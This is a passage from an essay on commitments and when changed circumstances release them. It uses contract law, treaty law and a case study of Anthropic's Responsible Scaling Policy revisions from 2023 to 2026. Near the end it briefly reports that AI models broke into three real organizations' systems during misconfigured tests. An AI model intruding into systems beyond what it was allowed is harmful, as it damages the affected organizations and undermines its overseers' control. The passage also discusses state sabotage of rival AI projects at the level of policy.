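Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different partial remedy in 2021, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. It applies to people who delegate a negotiation and cannot predict how their delegates will bargain. Suppose two farmers, Ann and Ben, send lawyers to settle a boundary, and a lawsuit will cost each farmer 10 if both lawyers refuse to yield. The farmers can tell their lawyers to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to replace any lawsuit with a mediation that costs each farmer 1 and settles the boundary as the court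 would have. Neither farmer ends up worse off, however the lawyers bargain, and both save 9 in a deadlock. The farmers do not have to agree on who deserves the land or how likely a deadlock is.

The guarantee holds only if the lawyers do not become more stubborn once deadlock is less damaging. Human lawyers probably would become more stubborn, but a program might follow the instruction exactly, which is one reason the idea interests people who study AI. The arrangement also does not settle who gets the land, so each farmer still has a reason to commit first, but it reduces the damage when both commit.

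### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a standing threat between states in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to physical strikes on data centers.

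The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but sabotage comes before the harm it is meant to prevent, whereas nuclear retaliation comes afterward and cannot undo the harm. This difference matters for Kavka's paradoxes because a state that believes a rival is close to a decisive advantage has an ordinary reason to carry out its threat of sabotage. The threat can be credible even if the state is not vengeful and has not bound itself in advance.

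Jason Ross Arnold objected that states cannot observe one another's progress as reliably as the proposal requires. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argued that its red lines were too vague and came too late. Defenders can answer that nuclear deterrence has also worked with vague red lines and imperfect intelligence. But a missile launch is much easier to recognize than a software project, and false alarms matter here too, because a state that strikes a data center that crossed no red line suffers retaliation and gains nothing.

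The threat may also speed up what it is meant to prevent. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its project or finish it sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to strike earlier. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational players could become more likely to attack in this way, because each fears what the other fears, even if neither wanted to attack at first.

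### Sincere pledges that turn out to be mistakes

People also commit themselves too early even without threats. They may misjudge what keeping a promise will require, or promise something they do not yet know how to measure, as Anthropic arguably did with some of the capability thresholds in its safety policy.

Gauthier considered a promise foolish if the promisor would have done better to make none. In his example, a man promises to meet someone tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting is only a minor inconvenience to the other person, Gauthier thought it rational to break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay, provided it is worth $100 to him. He could have paid less, but he is still better off than with no deal. If people broke such promises,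 nobody could trust an offer from a person who might later decide that it had been too generous.

This counts only the promisor's side, and Gauthier said he was discussing rationality, not morality. The promisee's side suggests a test to apply before promising. Ben stood to gain 1 point or lose 20 by lending his seed corn. Suppose Ann sincerely promises to return it but privately thinks she is 80 percent likely to manage. If Ben takes her word as certain, he loses 3.2 points on average by trusting her. She should make the promise only if he would still want it after hearing her estimate.

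There are several ways to make a more limited pledge, and each gives up some of what makes a pledge useful.

| Tool | Mistake it limits | What it costs in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Promising things one does not yet understand | Little for what remains, but others get no assurance about the rest, which may be what worries them |
| Expiry date | Staying bound by outdated rules | A lot with anyone whose plans run past the date |
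| Review by outsiders | Revising in one's own favor, or never revising | Little if the reviewers are independent, much if the promisor can choose or overrule them |
| Stated conditions | Changes that one can foresee | More, the likelier the condition is and the harder it is to check |

The loss from shortening a promise or adding a condition depends on how much others have to invest before they benefit. Suppose Ben can save 1 point a year by storing his corn with Ann, but must first spend 6 points clearing away his old granary. A ten-year promise is worth 4 points to him. With a five-year promise, he would lose a point unless she renewed it, so he keeps his granary unless he thinks there is at least a 20 percent chance that she will renew for another five years. If she instead promises ten years but adds a condition that has a 5 percent chance each year of ending the arrangement for good,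 relying on her is still worth about 1.6 points. At 10 percent a year, it is no longer worthwhile.

An expiry date therefore suits a pledge that people can rely on year by year, while a stated condition is better where they must invest early and can check whether it has been met. Neither helps with a mistake that nobody foresaw, which is where outside review is most useful. Ann could agree to be released only if the miller, whom Ben also trusts, finds that her barn has become unfit. Ben then depends on the miller's judgment instead of hers, and he would be unwise to accept if the miller owed her money.

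Ann can also wait before promising. If she has never stored corn through a wet winter, she can tell Ben that she intends to keep it safe and explain why she isn't sure she can. He may then keep his granary for another year, rather than rely on a promise she was in no position to make and clear it away.

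## Deciding whether changed circumstances release you

Even if Ann words a promise carefully, something may happen before it is due that makes it burdensome or pointless to keep. Courts have to decide such cases, so lawyers have developed tests for them. But under one influential legal theory, Ann needs no excuse for breaking a contract, as long as she pays for the other side's loss.

### Perform or pay

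In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the legal duty to keep a contract is no more than a prediction that a court will make you pay damages for breaking it. He was describing the law as it looks to a bad man, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. He thought this was the clearest way to study the law, but he did not claim it settles what a good man should do.

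Richard Posner, a judge known for applying economics to law, goes further in *Fault in American Contract Law* and treats a contract as an option to perform or pay. On his view, a seller who breaks a contract because someone else offers more is not to blame if he pays the damages, since he promised only to perform or pay.

Suppose Ben agrees to sell Ann a wagon for 100, payable on delivery. The wagon is worth 120 to her, so she stands to gain 20. Before he delivers it, a stranger offers him 150. If Ben sells to the stranger and pays Ann 20, he ends up with 130 instead of 100. Ann is as well off as if she had received the wagon, and it goes to someone who values it more. If the stranger had offered only 110, Ben would have had 90 left after paying Ann, so he would have kept his word. Economists call the first case an efficient breach. Klass (2014) explains in *Efficient Breach* that the simplest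 version of the theory recommends damages equal to the other party's lost gain, because such damages give people a reason to perform only when performing makes society better off.

If Ann knows that a seller strictly follows this policy, she can safely deal with him, because she gains 20 whether he delivers or pays. The policy therefore passes Christiano's test, unlike secretly giving away Ben's seed corn. But the example depends on four assumptions.

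- *Ben pays in full.* The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*, notes that American courts do not usually award lawyers' fees for breach of contract. If Ann must spend 12 to collect her 20, Ben may get away with offering her 8.
- *A court can measure Ann's loss.* Courts generally compensate only for consequences that were reasonably foreseeable when the parties made the contract. If Ann has since taken a hauling job that makes the wagon worth 180 to her, she may still receive only 20. Ben then gains 30 from the breach and she loses 60.
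- *Ben knows everyone who will lose.* If Ann has promised to cart her neighbors' grain in the wagon, they lose too, and he pays them nothing.
- *Renegotiating is costly.* Otherwise Ben could ask Ann to release him. She would accept anything above 20, and he could afford up to 50. Posner prefers damages because Ann and Ben would each have only the other to bargain with, and they might haggle until the stranger left.

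### Whether paying counts as keeping the promise

Even some defenders of damages reject this argument for them. Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, call the theory of efficient breach "vacuous" because, if bargaining costs nothing, the stranger gets the wagon whichever remedy the law provides. If a court would force Ben to deliver, he would pay Ann to release him, perhaps 35, which would split the surplus of 30 evenly. The theory therefore doesn't explain why Ann would agree to damages of 20 when she could have insisted on a right to the wagon.

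Markovits and Schwartz's own explanation is that Ann pays for the stronger right in the price. If a better offer turns up in one sale out of ten, and Ben would then have to give Ann 15 more than her damages, he will charge about 1.50 more for every wagon, so on average she gains nothing. A contract that guarantees delivery also costs more to write, and leads to harder bargaining when the seller wants to get out. They therefore think that commercial buyers would choose damages, and that a commercial contract is best understood as a promise either to deliver the goods or to hand over the buyer's lost gain. A seller breaks that promise only by doing neither. They limit this view to commerce. Someone who cancels dinner with a friend does not keep his promise by offering him $50.

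Shiffrin argues that people who make contracts make promises, and that a promisor must do what she promised unless the promisee consents. In her view, money is an appropriate substitute only if performance became impossible or very difficult for a good reason. She thinks that a person who promises to do something unless a better offer comes along has only stated an intention, and that a promisor cannot decide in advance that nobody may resent her for breaking her word. She worries that people find it harder to keep their promises when the law treats a breach as something to pay for. *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, a reply to Shiffrin, denies that awarding damages departs from what the morality of promising requires.

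Shiffrin's objection applies to a seller who reserves the right to change his mind and pays only if someone makes him. It applies less strongly to Ben if he and Ann both understood that he would either deliver or promptly pay, because she can rely on getting one or the other. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on what people think they have agreed to. Markovits and Schwartz quote the jurist Frederick Pollock, who objected in 1881 that a man who orders a coat from his tailor wants the coat, not insurance against not having it.

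### How people judge a breach

Most people seem to agree with Pollock. Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell (2023), in *Expecting Specific Performance*, found that ordinary people expect courts to give them exactly what they bargained for, even in many kinds of deals where the law provides only money. But people were less likely to expect this after being told briefly that courts sometimes award damages.

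In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009) asked people to judge cases online. Participants punished someone who deliberately broke a contract more severely than someone who caused the same loss through carelessness. They were less severe when they set the damages before any breach had happened. Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron had predicted this, reasoning that a breach makes the moral violation more obvious. In *Breach Is for Suckers*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010) suggest that people often see a breach as exploitation and as a failure to reciprocate.

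In *Morality, Compensation, and the Contractual Obligation*, Mittlaender (2019) estimates that most people do not consider a breach immoral if the promisee receives compensation. Without compensation, their judgment depends mainly on whether the outcome is unfair, and less on whether it is inefficient. This does not directly contradict the earlier findings, since condemning a breach is different from deciding how much someone should pay for it. But it suggests that Ben would be wrong to expect people to excuse him merely because the stranger valued the wagon more.

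Moral judgments also depend on the rules people think they are under. In *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions*, participants signed real contracts with one another, and their moral judgments of breach depended on whether the law's default remedy was to order performance. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, found that people were more accepting of a breach when the contract itself stated the damages. If Ben wants to be free to sell to a higher bidder, he should therefore write the payment of 20 into the contract, so that Ann can refuse or ask for a lower price.

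### Impracticability and frustration

Contract law also excuses some people from paying. Under the doctrine of *impracticability*, a promisor may escape liability when an event that both sides had assumed would not happen makes performance impossible or extremely burdensome. If lightning destroys the particular wagon Ben had agreed to sell, he isn't liable for failing to deliver it. The doctrine of *frustration* covers cases where performance is still possible but has lost its point. Suppose Ann hires a wagon for one day to take visitors to a fair, as its owner knows, and the fair is canceled. She could still use the wagon, but not for the purpose she hired it for.

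According to Mittlaender, courts may release a party who is trying to avoid exceptionally high losses, but not one who wants to profit from a better deal. Liberman (2015), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, finds a similar distinction in everyday morality. Suppose you have promised to go to a party where the host has plenty of other company. If your car breaks down and a cab would cost $50, you may stay home. If someone offers you $50 to work that evening, you should still go unless the host releases you.

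Posner would object that giving up $50 costs as much as spending it. Liberman answers that people make promises against a background of shared assumptions. The host assumed that you could travel in your usual way, but not that you would come only if nobody made you a better offer. This seems right, because people ask for promises largely to be protected against better offers. The stranger's offer of 150 is therefore a poor reason for Ben to say that circumstances have released him, even if it is a good reason to ask Ann for her consent.

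### Treaties and the other side's breach

The law of treaties has an even narrower excuse. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if all of these conditions hold:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent to the treaty.
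- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they have yet to perform.
- The state did not cause the change by breaking the treaty, or another international obligation to a party to it.

Suppose a country has agreed to send its neighbor a fixed amount of river water each year. If an unforeseen earthquake diverts the river, so that the country would have to pipe the water across a mountain range, it may have a case for being released from the treaty. It has no case if its farmers want more water because grain has become expensive, or if the river is dry because the country diverted it in violation of the treaty. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule on changed circumstances as well established in customary law, but says states may invoke it only in exceptional circumstances.

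A breach by the other side is a separate ground for release. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969) counts a breach as material if a party repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to its purpose. When a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one allows the other to suspend or end it. The same principle applies to Hume's farmers. If Ben stays home today, Ann does not have to help him tomorrow, but she still does if he only arrives an hour late. Suspending an agreement is often wiser than ending it, because the breach may turn out to have been a mistake.

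Article 60 also contains an exception. States may not suspend provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, even in response to a breach. The same reasoning applies to two mill owners who agree to lower their ponds in the flood season to protect the houses downstream. If one breaks the agreement, the other still has no right to endanger the people in those houses.

### A checklist

These rules suggest five questions for anyone who thinks that a change of circumstances has released them from a commitment.

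1. **Did you foresee the change, or cause it?** If you saw it coming and promised anyway, you probably accepted it. A change you caused is no excuse. In Liberman's example, a man who has promised his mother doughnuts cannot escape by burning down the doughnut shop. A mistaken belief can release you if the promise depended on it, but it must also have been essential to the other person's reason for accepting. Irene promises Harry a trip to Chicago because she wants to see a painting that turns out to be in New York. If Harry also wanted to see a different painting that really is in Chicago, she still has to take him.

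2. **Who took the risk?** Start with what the two of you said, then ask what the promise was for. If Ben promised to sell Ann hay all winter at a fixed price, he can't withdraw when hay becomes expensive, because she made the agreement to protect herself against exactly that. If nobody discussed the risk, Posner would assign it to whoever could insure against it more cheaply. Friends may owe each other more flexibility. Shiffrin cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that people who make informal promises should adjust their expectations when keeping them becomes unexpectedly hard.

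3. **Who can release you?** Normally only the person to whom you made the promise can do so, and you should ask if you can. It isn't enough to be confident that the answer would be yes. Liberman imagines an accommodating brother who would release you from anything, even if he had been relying on you and you had no good excuse. His good nature does not make your promises to him worthless.

4. **Who has relied on you?** Liberman thinks the reason for breaking a promise must be weightier the more the promise matters to the other person. Suppose you promise to fly to a friend's wedding and then lose your job. If she is a former classmate who has invited 200 people, you may stay home. If she is your closest friend, and offended relatives by leaving them out so that she could invite you, you should probably find the money. The threshold also rises if the other person has spent money because of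 your promise or has already done their part.

5. **What do you still owe?** Being justified in breaking a promise does not usually end the matter. You should warn the other person as early as you can, explain, and do the next best thing. Liberman makes an exception where the other person did wrong in obtaining the promise, for instance by deceiving you. If you had no good excuse, you owe more.

Suppose Ann is storing Ben's seed corn, as she promised, when a January storm tears the roof off her barn. She did not foresee or cause the damage, and she can no longer keep the corn there. But Ben cleared away his own granary because of her promise, and he can't sow in spring without the corn. She should cover it, tell him that day and help him find another dry place for it. If the roof instead blew off because she had put off repairing it, she should also replace whatever spoiled.

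### Why public pledges fit contract law poorly

Suppose one of the mill owners, acting alone, publicly pledges to lower his pond whenever the river is high. Contract law offers the households downstream little help because, as Shiffrin explains, it enforces only promises that someone gave something in exchange for or reasonably relied on to their detriment. Nobody gave the mill owner anything for his pledge. A family that built its house by the river because of the pledge might have a claim, but most families already lived there.

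Damages are also impossible to calculate. If he breaks the pledge for one wet week, a court may be able to estimate what he earned by running the mill, but not what a slightly higher risk of flooding cost each family. He also has no single person to ask for release. Some families might agree in return for cheaper flour, but they cannot consent for the others, and some households may never have heard of the pledge.

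The argument for efficient breach therefore does not excuse the mill owner. Ben could sell the wagon to the stranger because Ann received her 20, but the mill owner would keep the whole gain and leave the families with the risk. If he decides that the gain is worth it, he is deciding in his own favor how much their losses matter, and nobody is in a position to correct him.

Most of the checklist still applies. If the mill owner wants to withdraw because a rival has taken his customers, he can hardly call that unforeseen, since anyone who pledges restraint in a competitive trade should expect some rivals not to follow. Anthropic's revision of its safety policy raises the same question. The mill owner could have said at the start that his pledge depended on what his rivals did, so the families would have known how much to rely on it. If he didn't, he should announce and explain any change before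 the next flood season, and give them time to strengthen their walls or move.

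## Judging a developer's pledge: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023–2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a public pledge, much as the mill owner might have done. Since September 2023 it had promised not to train or release dangerous AI models without adequate safeguards. The main reason it gave for the change was that competitors might not hold back too. The successive versions of the policy are public, and people inside and outside the company have argued over them in detail, so the case is useful practice for judging a company's pledge.

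The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was built from *if-then commitments*: if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would put certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the website of the AI governance institute GovAI.

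### How the wording changed

The important parts of a pledge's text are what the company promises to do, what triggers the promise, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and how the company can get out of it.

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and it could revise the policy. It could also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing toward an imminent global catastrophe.

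The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The May 2025 version kept that sentence. But a footnote in the second version made the commitment easier to relax. If another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

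Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap whose goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

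Anthropic still pledges to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defined as models that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* It has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
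- *All its rivals are careful.* It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. So in a close race with at least one careless rival, the case people worry about most, Anthropic has not promised to delay.

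| Version | What Anthropic undertook to do if its safeguards fell short | What would free it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | An extreme emergency, or a revision of the policy |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The same | Also a rival passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Publish its assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead | No delay to be freed from, unless it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful |

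Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so too or if it has a clear lead.

The 2023 text reads like an unconditional cooperator's pledge. The new conditions resemble those of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people she expects to do the same. To do this, she has to be able to judge the others. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, thinks it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have or how capable their unreleased models are. He expected the new conditions, as written, to do little good or harm.

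### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Whether this justifies continuing depends on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose the other developers create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and Anthropic's models would add 1 percentage point. If Anthropic's research and example lower the risk from the others by 2 points, the total is 9 percent and the world is safer if Anthropic continues. If they lower it by only half a point, the total is 10.5 percent and Anthropic should stop. Anthropic makes this estimate itself and profits if the answer is to continue. As a partial safeguard, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside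 trustees, must approve any Risk Report in which this kind of reasoning plays a major role.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its announcement of the new version (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of biological weapons. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more capable models had appeared before it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Such uncertain evidence persuaded few of them, and American politics had meanwhile turned toward competitiveness and growth.

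The higher levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. The research organization RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way for the company to be ready by then except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

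Karnofsky's further reason concerned honesty. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its own policy would require it to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model had not. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure. On February 10 of the same month, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy updates that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the point of automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold. This supports Karnofsky's complaint, but it also looks as if the company moved the threshold as its models approached it.

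Finally, Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy. Karnofsky thought of the original as a first draft and had always expected a new kind of risk policy to change fundamentally. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's introduction to them suggested that if cautious developers slowed down and others rushed ahead, a developer could continue, provided it had exhausted other ways of preventing the risk and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. In a later article on if-then commitments, Karnofsky suggested a clause that would release a developer if a rival that had not accepted the same limits was about to overtake it.

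### What people had been told

The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic's staff described the policy as much firmer than it was. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not make their systems secure against state-backed hackers. He exempted Karnofsky from this criticism, having found him clear and consistent on the subject.

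Habryka's best-known written example is an exchange in which someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment, and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger says he was only explaining where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic would not move them. Habryka is unconvinced because he thinks a company that can move a line whenever it wants to cross it has not told anyone when it will pause.

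Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks that particular exchange is a poor example but accepts the general complaint. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments". He called this poor judgment that deserves criticism, his own included.

Critics also objected to the form of the pledge. Mowshowitz wrote, "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that." The 2024 escape clause contained something like this, but he read it as a provision for emergencies, not as a general condition that Anthropic would hold back only if others did. Under the new version, Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold without the recommended safeguards. The LessWrong commenter aysja thought it was misleading to present this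 change as the natural growth of a living document, because people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure that made the policy worth having.

Karnofsky replied that if he had hoped for a voluntary pause, he would have argued for one. He had always hoped that such policies would lead to regulation, show which safeguards were practical and push companies to build them. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what and who had made important plans based on it.

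### The earlier assurances about the frontier

Some critics distrusted the change because it reminded them of an earlier dispute. Ruben Bloom, another member of the LessWrong community, wrote that in 2022 Anthropic employees defended their work to him by saying the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. When that assurance lapsed, he said, they pointed to the RSP instead. By April 2026 Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier.

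The evidence here is much weaker than for the RSP. Habryka himself says it is largely private, and many of the Anthropic employees he raised the matter with denied that the company had advanced the frontier. Mowshowitz allows that Anthropic may never have strictly promised anything, and that the message may have changed as people repeated it. But he says the company must have known that people believed it and were basing major life decisions on it, and he saw no sign that anyone corrected them. Thomas thinks talk of not pushing the frontier did more than the RSP to recruit people concerned about safety.

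Under Scanlon's principle, an employee who deliberately gave someone this assurance would owe that person something, even if the company had not put it in writing. What Anthropic as a whole owed is harder to determine, but a company that knows others are relying on a false impression of its policy should at least correct that impression. Someone who hears such an assurance can ask for it in writing, with the name of whoever has the authority to give it.

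### Whether circumstances had changed enough

The checklist for changed circumstances starts with whether the promisor foresaw the change or caused it. Anthropic could hardly have been surprised by competition, since METR had discussed that danger in 2023. It can more plausibly claim to have been surprised by how ambiguous the tests turned out to be. Commenters disagree about whether it helped cause the unfavorable political climate. One argued that developers are partly responsible for public willingness to slow down, and that Anthropic's chief executive had used his essays to dismiss the idea of a pause. Another answered that publishing information about risks and inviting outside review, as the new policy provides, are good ways for a company to promote legislation.

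People wanted a pledge from Anthropic largely because they feared that competition would tempt it to cut corners, just as Ann wanted a fixed price for hay in case hay became expensive. Competition is therefore a weak excuse for changing the pledge. From October 2024 the escape clause did put part of this risk on the public, with notice, but it applied only once a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead "has not yet arisen". So it was changing the pledge in anticipation of that situation, and did not claim that the old condition had been met.

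Nobody outside the company could release Anthropic from its pledge. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A right to revise is a real condition if everyone understands it, but this one was so broad that it could cover anything, like Ann's promise to return the corn "unless I think it better not to".

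Critics and recruits seem to have relied on the pledge more than customers did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who questioned Thomas about the change, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the RSP to dismiss critics, to recruit people concerned about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas granted that it had played some part in recruiting but disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Christiano's test gives a rough measure of this reliance. If everyone had known in 2023 that Anthropic would drop the pause once it looked too costly, some recruits would have taken other jobs, and some critics would have pressed harder for laws.

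Anthropic still owed early warning, an explanation and the next best thing to keeping its pledge. It explained itself at length and published a first Risk Report and Roadmap with the new policy. Its warning to outsiders came late. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, and Thomas says staff could read early discussions of something similar that January. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic republished its policy with the sentence about "a public commitment" intact. In the same revision it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which it activated that month, so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Although Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the final changes only shortly before the announcement, Anthropic could have told readers a year earlier that it was reconsidering the pause.

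### Whether Anthropic should have made the pledge

The RSP brought benefits. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons as it did without something very much like the RSP, because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish such frameworks.

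Almost none of this depended on an unconditional promise to pause. Karnofsky writes that the policy worked inside the company because everyone knew that its leaders had publicly adopted a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. He also does not believe that any frontier developer would unilaterally pause for long because of such a policy. If people at Anthropic shared this view in 2023, the pledge had the same fault as Ann's overconfident promise to return the corn, because the public would have valued it much less if it had heard an honest estimate of the chance that Anthropic would keep it. If they sincerely expected to pause, they promised too much too early, since they had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

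Habryka reaches the same conclusion more bluntly. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. A better pledge would have committed the company to the safeguards it knew how to build, and to a pause only under certain conditions about its rivals. It would have said so in the main text, in words employees could repeat accurately.

### Whether it was right to change it

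Even the harshest critics rarely argue that Anthropic should have kept the pledge simply because it had promised to. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks it would be strange to do so because of the RSP.

Williams and Freund consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which in its view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could openly drop the pledge, explain why and add other measures. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to prefer the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

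Their comparison leaves out the option of keeping a narrower pledge. Anthropic could, for instance, have promised not to be the first to cross a threshold without the recommended safeguards, and to publish the evidence before following a rival across it. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the escape clause, but rejected this because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from and because he expected that using the clause would alarm nobody. He also thinks promises to pause are too risky when a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing. These objections to keeping the old policy are weaker against a promise about Anthropic's own conduct while it is ahead.

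It was reasonable for Anthropic to give up the old promise, but it could have made other firm promises in its place. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or spending for the Roadmap's safety goals, and board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain level of capability. These promises would be a small burden and would not depend on what rivals did.

### What the change cost in trust

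Breaking a promise reduces trust even when the reason is good. Suppose an observer in 2023 thought Anthropic equally likely to be steadfast, giving up a burdensome pledge only for strong reasons, or opportunistic, giving it up whenever keeping it became difficult. If a steadfast company would have abandoned this pledge 20 percent of the time and an opportunistic one 90 percent, the observer who sees it abandoned should put the chance that Anthropic is steadfast at about 18 percent. If a steadfast company that abandons a pledge does so early and openly 80 percent of the time, and an opportunistic one 40 percent, then abandoning it that way raises the figure to about 31 percent, still well below the initial 50 percent.

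Williams and Freund had expected little of the pause commitment, so they lost little confidence, and they think Anthropic can rebuild trust by following through on the new policy. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to, but he now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent and wants Anthropic's employees to say "intending" instead of "committed". The change could also affect other developers' promises. If the company that invented the framework calls its central promise unrealistic, competitors have an excuse to weaken their own without publishing anything in exchange.

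Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and these versions give mixed evidence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But Anthropic had promised in February to share unredacted reports with all its regular-clearance staff, and by July it promised this only for at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest. It also rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team. Under the later test, it must be able to replace a scarce world-class specialist, which is harder, although Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm that counts from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it.

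Anthropic also clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy does not cover.

That summer Anthropic did pause some of its work, though the RSP did not require it to. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured tests. On August 31, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train).

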